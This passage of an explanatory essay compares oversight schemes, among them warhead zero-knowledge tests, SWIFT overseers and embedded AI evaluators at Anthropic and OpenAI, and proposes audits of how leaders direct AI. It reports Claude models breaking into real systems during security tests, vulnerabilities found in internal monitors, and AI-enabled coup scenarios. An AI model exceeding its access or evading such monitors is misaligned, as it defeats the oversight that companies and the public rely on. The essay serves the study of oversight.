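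Congress may go further with a bill that senators from both parties reintroduced in February 2026. It would require a public docket with basic facts about every criminal surveillance order, much like Smith's cover sheet. According to their announcement, *Wyden, Daines, Booker and Lee Reintroduce Bill to Create Transparency* (2026), courts issue hundreds of thousands of these orders a year and still typically seal them indefinitely. The bill would limit each seal to 180 days, although the government could ask for renewals. A section-by-section summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) mentions no cryptography.

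A plain docket would provide much of what AUDIT offers. The public could count the orders and see when a seal was due to expire, and judges wouldn't have to rely on mathematics that few of them understand. But a docket can't show whether an agency followed its order. The bill would require agencies to tell the court when they searched the wrong account or received data the order did not cover, but this safeguard would depend on their honesty.

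The cost and difficulty of cryptography were probably not the main obstacles. The bill offers state and tribal courts up to $25 million in grants just to keep better dockets, and the Washington case took nine years even though it involved no new technology.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with warheads. Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors could check compliance by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real one. Otherwise a country could dismantle fakes and keep its warheads. Inspectors can use radiation detectors to distinguish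 real warheads from fakes, but the readings would also reveal secrets of the design.

An information barrier is a device that takes sensitive readings, compares them with agreed limits and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) summarises a seminar with two former IAEA officials who worked on the project. The device was to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes was right for a weapon, and how much plutonium there was. Inspectors would then seal the container and monitor it until the plutonium had gone through a "black box" plant that turned it into an unclassified form.

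With a test like this, the host knows exactly how much plutonium it can remove without failing. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms, a country could take half the plutonium out of a warhead containing four kilograms and still pass. Glaser and colleagues therefore prefer to compare each warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

Both approaches need measuring equipment, which neither side has much reason to trust. As Physics World points out, an inspector could use an information barrier to steal secret readings, and the weapon's owner could rig it so that a harmless object passed as a warhead. Each side therefore needs assurance about the device, but their needs conflict. A host would be unlikely to let an inspector take away a device that had just measured a real warhead, but the host could alter a device that stayed behind. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's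 side of the Trilateral Initiative, listed this among the initiative's unresolved problems.

The UK and Norway tried to solve this problem by designing the equipment together. In 2009 each country built an information barrier to a shared design, and they completed a second joint system in 2010, according to a UK government presentation (2012). They also practised inspections, which are described in slides from JAEA (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed country, and the UK played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors to watch Torland dismantle a mock warhead. The two countries swapped roles in 2010.

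Even close allies found this difficult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise that the United States and the UK sponsored in 2010 and 2011. The monitoring team assumed that it could check the equipment and reject any of it without giving reasons. The host team expected an equal say in those checks. This caused confusion and friction, even though the exercise involved no real warheads.

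### Preloaded detectors

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, proposes a way to compare two warheads without recording the sensitive readings. A machine fires neutrons through the object at a row of detectors, much as an X-ray machine makes an image. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector enough bubbles that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

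In this example there are three detectors, and each would register 1,000 bubbles if nothing stood in the way.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's secret preload | 700 | 450 | 200 |
| Added through the reference warhead | 300 | 550 | 800 |
| Total for the reference warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added through a fake with a lighter centre | 300 | 750 | 800 |
| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

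The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead, these are all about 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted without coming, so they reveal nothing about the design. For the fake, the totals in the middle are noticeably different from 1,000.

Totals vary because the neutrons arrive at random. With an average of 1,000, a detector will usually be within about 32 of that figure, so 1,200 is far too high to be due to chance. The preload has to be random too. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in the left detector, only the other 300 would vary, and the total would usually stay within about 17 of 1,000. An inspector who saw many such results could work out the 300 from how little they varied. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons as well, which makes the total vary as much as it would if no object blocked the neutrons.

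A dishonest host could prepare a second set of detectors to match the fake, with 250 in the middle instead of 450. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. The fake's set has a 50% chance of ending up on the reference warhead, where the middle detector would read 800. The host is then caught, and the inspector also learns something about how the two objects differ, so cheating could expose the design that the host wants to protect. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

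Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used seven detectors and, in place of a warhead, a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. The target was 1,191 bubbles per detector, summed over ten exposures.

When the test object matched the reference, the totals varied randomly around the target, as expected. The system clearly detected three of the four fakes, in which the team had swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. In the fourth, they replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so the verdict would depend on how strict a test the two sides had agreed on. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter test or more repetitions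 for differences this small.

They also calculated the odds for a larger inspection, with one reference warhead and nine others. Suppose all nine are fakes and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host has a one-in-ten chance that the only honest set of detectors ends up on the reference warhead, in which case everything matches. Otherwise, the host still has a 10% chance of escaping detection. The host's total chance of success is therefore 19%, which a second independent round would cut to about 4%.

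### How far the detectors solve the trust problem

Bubble detectors contain no electronics, so neither side can hide a chip or a radio in them. In Philippe and colleagues' protocol, the host makes the detectors, but the inspector can take some home to test and can ask to re-test others after the measurement. Each side also measures the neutron beam with its own instrument. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020), the inspector makes the detectors instead and records how each one scatters laser light. This pattern works like a fingerprint, so the host cannot swap in another detector. The host can pick some detectors at random and take them apart to look for hidden devices.

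These methods replace trust in one device with random checks that either side can make, but some risks remain. The neutrons leave the detectors slightly radioactive, and an inspector who could measure this might learn something about the preload, so the host has to make sure that the inspector only counts bubbles. Princeton's announcement of the experiment, which Innovation Toronto reprinted, also listed the problem of how to store preloaded detectors in a way that both sides trust, and doubts about whether neutrons can safely be fired at real warheads.

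The comparison also depends on having a genuine reference warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes one way to get one. Inspectors visit a missile base unannounced and pick a warhead at random from those in service, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. Both sides then guard it until the test. The method checks only the warheads that the host presents, so it can't detect one hidden in a bunker, just as AUDIT's ledger can't show an order that nobody entered.

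### Why no treaty has used these tests

No treaty appears to have used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to confirm that a warhead is real. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018) says that arms treaties have long lacked a reliable verification method that protects secrets. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023), researchers had not fully worked out an optimal method after decades of work.

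Part of the explanation is that the treaties never needed one, because counting missiles and bombers was enough. Glaser and colleagues hoped in 2012 that the next round of talks would cover warheads in storage, but no such treaty followed before New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. That month, a US official presented the expiry as a reason to move beyond older ideas about arms control, according to a summary in a bibliography by the Center for Global Security Research (2026).

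The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons. By 2002 it had produced a method and a model legal agreement, and an international conference had called on governments to complete and implement it. But both countries had elected new leaders, who decided, in Shea's words, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". They left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, and neither did. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the device in 2009, after the governments had lost interest.

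Shea and Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, think this was a lost opportunity and that the technical problems could have been overcome. They may be too optimistic, since both had worked on the project and it ended without settling how to trust the equipment. But the governments never got far enough for that problem to stop them.

The banks that helped design Anthropic's monitoring scheme had a reason to accept a check, because they wanted to use Anthropic's models. The US courts and the nuclear powers could carry on without one. A government asked to prove how it uses AI may well do without one too, unless a court, a parliament or another country can withhold something it wants.

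Work on warhead inspections has continued without a treaty. A partnership founded in 2015 brought together more than 25 countries to study the subject (Chambers, 2020). In a 2022 exercise described by the University of Hamburg, an international team inspected the dismantling of a warhead in the fictional country of Ipindovia, under a fictional treaty. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood argue that the Trilateral Initiative's model agreement could still serve as the basis for a real one.

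## Trusted intermediaries: embedded evaluators and earlier overseers

Many institutions let a trusted intermediary examine their confidential information. An auditor reads a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them, and US regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Warhead inspectors, by contrast, wanted a machine that showed only a green or red light, because neither side would let an outsider study its weapons. Trusted intermediaries need no cryptography, but they raise the recursive oversight problem, because everyone else has to decide whether to believe them.

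In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. The evaluators mainly study how the companies' models behave and how well the companies monitor those models. Their announced tasks do not include checking what executives tell the models to do, but anyone who did check that would need similar access and would face similar arguments about its terms.

### METR at Anthropic

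Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that every leading AI company should give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to start without waiting for its rivals.

A month later Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun embedding evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

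Anthropic uses intermediaries because it wants to account for its decisions in public but can't publish all the evidence. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, would help competitors. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is hard to dispute, since Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily.

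### The four OpenAI pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilots appear much more restrictive than Altman promised.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on each request for further access. It supplies computing and office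 space but does not pay Transluce.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction would be serious in an audit of AI use, because a company's executives can use a new model before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. In exchange, Transluce can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

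Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has a longer pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the publication terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

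Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation "attestation", though no hardware is involved. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an engineer told Apollo about a hidden problem, Apollo therefore couldn't publish it on the engineer's word alone, but readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

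| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine controls | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request them for confidential information | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
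| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Employees' statements need confirmation | Nothing about internal-only models |
| How access ends | Anthropic can withdraw it | The pilot expires | The pilot expires, with a broader one intended for early 2027 |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's pilot at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks like contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

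### METR's October review

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports under earlier terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

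Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them in the internal version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers who couldn't see those examples still learned that the public report made the monitoring look more reliable than it was, so anyone who had judged it from public evidence should now trust it less. The warning is fairly believable because it was unwelcome to the company that supplied the evidence. But readers couldn't tell how much less to trust the monitoring. The examples might have shown a few missed cases or a monitor that rarely worked, and no other expert could check whether METR had read too much into them.

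METR's review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They saw more than the public did, but only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked a failure, or left it out of both the internal and public versions, the reviewers would not have known. METR's embedded team now has access that should make such gaps easier to find.

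Anthropic also had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor points after the company's comments. Even an unused veto matters, because readers have to consider that other reviews might have been blocked. Suppose an evaluator wrote ten reviews, four of them damaging, and the company quietly blocked three of the damaging ones. The public would see seven reviews, one of them damaging, so the rate would appear to be 14% instead of 40%.

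### The evidence that Anthropic redacted in November

METR went further in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026) describes the access in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Between August and October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

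Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple had been 1.3 or 3. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

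Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions do more damage here than in a financial audit, where readers can look up the standards the auditor had to apply. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this that anyone could cleanly prove false. METR's own staff did not agree unanimously, and another competent team might have reached a different figure from the same evidence.

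### The overseers of SWIFT searches

An older scheme, the US Treasury's programme for tracing terrorists' money, gave its overseers a power that no AI evaluator has. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over data. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and a 2010 agreement between the EU and the US allowed it to continue with new safeguards.

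Under the agreement, a Treasury analyst may search the data only if they already have evidence linking the target to terrorism. Independent overseers can review every search, as it happens or afterwards, and can ask for more justification or block a search. The European Commission appoints one of them, subject to American agreement and a security clearance. According to the joint reviews that the EU and the US carry out every few years, overseers have questioned some searches and stopped others. The reviews have generally concluded that the US kept to the agreement.

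The overseers work where the searches happen, so analysts don't choose which searches to show them. But outsiders learn about the overseers' work mainly from the joint reviews. METR, by contrast, can publish its disagreement with Anthropic but can't stop the company from doing anything.

A second safeguard worked badly at first. Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that each American request for data is as narrow as possible. When Europol's data protection supervisors inspected its work in November 2010, they found the written requests too vague to check. American officials had explained them orally, on condition that Europol's staff took no notes, so the supervisors couldn't tell what Europol had relied on. Europol also receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to approve requests.

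The supervisors kept a later report secret. After a member of the European Parliament complained, the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies, tried to inspect the report, but the US withheld permission. The Ombudsman closed the case in 2014 without reading the report.

The overseers can also only check searches of the data that SWIFT hands over. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency was also accessing SWIFT's network directly. An overseer watching the Treasury's analysts could not have determined whether this was true. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, while the Commission accepted American assurances that the US had not broken it.

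### The Huawei centre

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened a centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 to examine its own products on behalf of the British government. Huawei paid the staff, who had British security clearances and could read the company's source code. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself.

The government let Huawei remain the employer of the centre's staff, partly to preserve their access to the company's code and engineers. But the government gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the leading role in senior appointments. It also set up an oversight board led by a GCHQ official, with members from government, the telecoms operators and Huawei. The board published a report every year, and outside auditors checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre.

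The board's early reports were reassuring, but from 2018 it could give only "limited assurance" that the centre's work was enough to manage the risks to British networks. The following year it described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, plus 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Keeping so many copies up to date is very difficult, and some had publicly known flaws. The centre also could not be confident that the source code it had read matched the software running in British networks, because Huawei's builds were not reproducible.

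The centre's staff therefore reported findings that embarrassed the company that paid them. GCHQ's say over appointments probably helped, as did the board's duty to report publicly and the presence of customers deciding whether to buy. But the findings did not force quick repairs, and in 2019 the board saw no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. When Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, ministers mainly cited new American sanctions that cut the company off from its usual chips.

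### Noticing what nobody specified

Britain's experts found careless engineering in Huawei's equipment, which could let in attackers from any country. They did not attribute the defects to state interference, although public worry had centred on back doors that the Chinese state might have planted. The equipment might have passed a test designed only to look for planted back doors. A zero-knowledge proof and an AI auditor with forty questions have the same limitation, because each checks only what somebody thought to ask about.

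METR noticed something similar in the wording of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It took a reader to notice that the wording left the wrong impression, because the public statement was consistent with the estimate and a program comparing the two might have found nothing wrong.

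Outsiders can also improve a company's own checks by asking for material. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts that METR had requested, Anthropic's staff discovered a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

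According to METR's *Updates*, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks also depend on a company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every deployment and what staff do after an alarm. An outsider who tests only the finished model doesn't see these procedures.

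Embedded evaluators, however, can't read every transcript. If METR's six embedded staff each read one a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would need more than 600 years to read 481 million. They have to rely on samples and on software to choose what to read. If the company supplies that software, they need some way to check that it doesn't filter out anything they should see.

### Access, pay and the right to disagree

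A host that dislikes an investigation can hinder it more easily than stop it, by refusing a request, taking a week to answer, or explaining something only orally, as the Americans did with Europol. An intermediary is much more useful if the host can't do this quietly. Transluce's right to publish OpenAI's refusals is a good protection because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse. The SWIFT overseers' authority to review every search is better still, because they don't need to make requests that could be refused.

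The same applies to ending access. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through. If nobody outside knew which companies had joined, one could leave before an unwelcome finding without embarrassment. Anthropic has announced METR's access publicly, so it would at least have to explain why the six staff had gone. Removing the SWIFT overseers lawfully would be a much larger step, because the US would have to withdraw from an international agreement.

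An evaluator who needs the host's money may soften its findings to keep the contract. Before the 2010 agreement, SWIFT used the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton as an outside auditor of the Treasury's searches. Civil liberties groups objected in 2006 that the firm also earned large sums from the US government. METR is in a stronger position because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The Huawei centre shows that people can report honestly on the company that pays them, but an outside agency helped choose its senior staff, and that agency's reputation was at stake if they missed something.

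Evaluators who are paid independently can still have social ties to people at the companies they evaluate. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would disqualify anyone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. AI companies may struggle to meet such a standard soon, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them know one another. OpenAI's protocols require disclosure of conflicts and include cooling-off periods, which should reduce the problem.

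The worst case is an intermediary that secretly works for someone else. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company, and they had many of its machines weakened so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in 2020. Most employees had not known who owned the company, so their honesty could not protect its customers. An overseer should therefore find out who owns and funds any intermediary it relies on, and who owns and funds the makers of the chips and software behind an enclave.

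Even an honest intermediary can have confidential information stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It now holds more of Anthropic's secrets than it did then, so attackers have more reason to try again.

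An intermediary also needs to be free to say publicly that its host is wrong. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But neither review threatened to stop the release of a valuable product, and a company might not tolerate one that did.

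### Who may read the redacted parts

Redaction can weaken this freedom even when a company uses it in good faith, because the intermediary may publish a criticism without its supporting evidence. A second reader with no stake in the company could check the redacted parts. In November the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, because the redacted details could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

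Byrne (2026) replied for the committee the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping the details from the public, but said Anthropic could still show them to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee would then have been a second intermediary, able to tell the public whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence without revealing that evidence.

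## Applying the techniques to the people who direct frontier AI

Checking what executives or ministers have told a model to do is harder than evaluating the model itself, because these people often control the evidence and have a lot to lose from it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who seizes power illegally has so far needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn others. A highly capable AI system that obeys whoever directs it could do their work instead. A leader could also have a hidden loyalty trained into systems that other people will rely on, or restrict the most capable models to a small group. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules that bind their own leaders, log how people use the models, audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share information with outsiders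 about capabilities and computing power.

Those logs and audits would be full of company or state secrets. Bluemke and colleagues argued in 2023 that privacy tools could let small organisations audit information they cannot see, which might create new checks and balances. In one of their proposals, a company shares control of a model with an outside party, which then knows how and when the company uses it. In another, people report AI accidents anonymously while proving that they work for a particular institution.

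### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of an AI company. The audits would cover both the company's public products and the models it uses only internally.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Ready | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
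| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly through an API | Any deliberate concealment | Now | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with sample logs, computing records and interviews | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Collusion between several parties, or sabotaged monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
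| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The lower two levels are poorly suited to checking leaders. At AAL-2 the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, but a chief executive who had used a model to sabotage a rival would have a strong reason to do so. Brundage and colleagues say that even at AAL-3, a very sceptical party would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is designed to catch deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden uses of a model. Auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, attack their own monitoring equipment to find its weaknesses, and pay employees who revealed computing power that the company had not accounted for.

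Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. The table's dates for these two levels depend on large investments beginning soon after January 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs need to become much more efficient, and enclave tests have to work on frontier models. Auditors also lack reliable ways to tell whether a system has changed since they approved it or whether a company has left something out. METR's access at Anthropic, which Anthropic can withdraw, does not carry the authority that AAL-3 describes.

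The paper also warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. AI companies keep many versions of a model, including research copies and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A leader with bad intentions would probably choose a copy without the usual safeguards, so an audit of leaders has to start with a list of every copy and who can use it.

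### One design, step by step

The techniques in the earlier cases can be combined. Suppose a law requires an AI company to show that nobody inside it has used its models to interfere in an election or break into a rival's computers. The company has objected to handing over its records, and a court has upheld the objection.

The company would first have to route every request to a model through one gateway program that records who sent it and when, the version of the model, the full instructions and the answer. The gateway would also have to record messages between AI agents and trace each one back to the person who started the work. Otherwise an executive could give a vague order and leave the agents to write the incriminating instructions.

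Every few minutes, the gateway would send several outsiders a commitment to the new records, along with the number of records. The company could still alter a record before the commitment went out, so the interval should be short.

A secure enclave would check the records against the commitments, then run the agreed queries. A language model would read every record and flag any that seemed to break the rules. The overseer would see only the number of flagged records.

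An intermediary, such as a retired judge with a small technical staff, would open the flagged records and ask the company to explain them. The intermediary would tell the overseer whether the explanations held up, and a court would settle disputes over what to publish, as in the ledger for sealed surveillance orders.

| Step | What it adds | Whom the overseer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Record each instruction | Evidence of who ordered what | Whoever writes and runs the gateway, and anyone who could go around it |
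| Publish a commitment | Later changes become visible | At least one outsider who keeps the commitments |
| Run agreed questions in an enclave | Every record gets read, and few people see any | The chip maker, the owner of the building, and whoever chose the questions and the model |
| Let an intermediary follow up | Judgement about context | The intermediary, and whoever appoints and pays them |

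The first step is the weakest, because the audited company would normally run the gateway itself. The second needs the least trust, because one honest outsider is enough. The third would need a machine outside the company's control and, given the failures of November 2026, carefully reviewed software.

### Finding one instruction in a million

Suppose the gateway has committed to a million records, one of which contains a forbidden instruction. If the intermediary opens 1,000 records at random, the chance of finding it is 0.1%. For a 95% chance, they would have to open 950,000.

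Random checks work much better against frequent abuse. If there are k forbidden records among N, and the intermediary opens n of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

With 1,000 forbidden records in the million, opening 1,000 gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Opening 3,000 raises this to about 95%.

Financial auditors can often accept these odds because a few small errors in a company's accounts matter little. But a single instruction could be enough for a highly capable and obedient system to carry out a cyberattack or a campaign to discredit a court, so the most important records could also be the rarest.

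Using a machine could make it practical to read every record. A person who spent one minute on each record would need about eight years of full-time work to read a million. At 2,000 tokens per record and a dollar per million tokens, a model could read them all for about $2,000.

Suppose the model catches 90% of forbidden instructions and wrongly flags one innocent record in a thousand. It would flag about 1,000 innocent records, so the intermediary would have about as much to read as with the random sample, but the chance of finding the single forbidden instruction would be 90% instead of 0.1%. Even if a careful executive disguised the instruction so well that the model had only a 10% chance of catching it, that chance would still be a hundred times higher than with the random sample.

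As with misuse alerts, the model should also read each person's requests together, in case an executive splits one order into many harmless-looking requests. To protect innocent people's privacy, a second, more careful model could filter the flagged records before the intermediary opens any, though it might miss the same kinds of disguised requests as the first.

Random sampling would still help measure how many forbidden records the model misses. If the intermediary opened 1,000 unflagged records at random and found five forbidden ones, the model would probably have missed about 5,000 in the full set. Even if the intermediary found none, the model could still have missed as many as 3,000.

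### Use that nobody recorded

All these calculations assume that the forbidden instruction is among the million records. Suppose one company's million records cover all its AI use, while a second company has the same records but also ran a model for its chief executive on a server that bypassed the gateway. Any proof about the records depends only on the records, the agreed program and some random numbers, so the two companies could produce identical commitments, attestations and zero-knowledge proofs. A check that accepts the first company must therefore also accept the second, however good the cryptography is.

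To tell the companies apart, the overseer needs evidence from outside the records, such as computing power use, network traffic or staff testimony. Researchers have studied most of these sources as ways to verify international agreements on AI.

**Computing-power accounting** compares what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips do. Inspectors check parts of the register by repeating some of the work, and the data centre then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a serious violation.

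This method is best suited to detecting large violations. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the accounts were accurate to within 1%, 720,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed, which is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month and probably enough to keep thousands of AI agents working. A few hundred improper requests that each took ten minutes on one chip would use only about 50 chip-hours, well within that margin of error.

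Some of the necessary data already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, but they do not cover computers an organisation owns and runs itself. NVIDIA's H100 chips also contain counters that track their calculations to help find faults, but Ansari considers these the weakest kind of meter against a determined cheat because software can access them.

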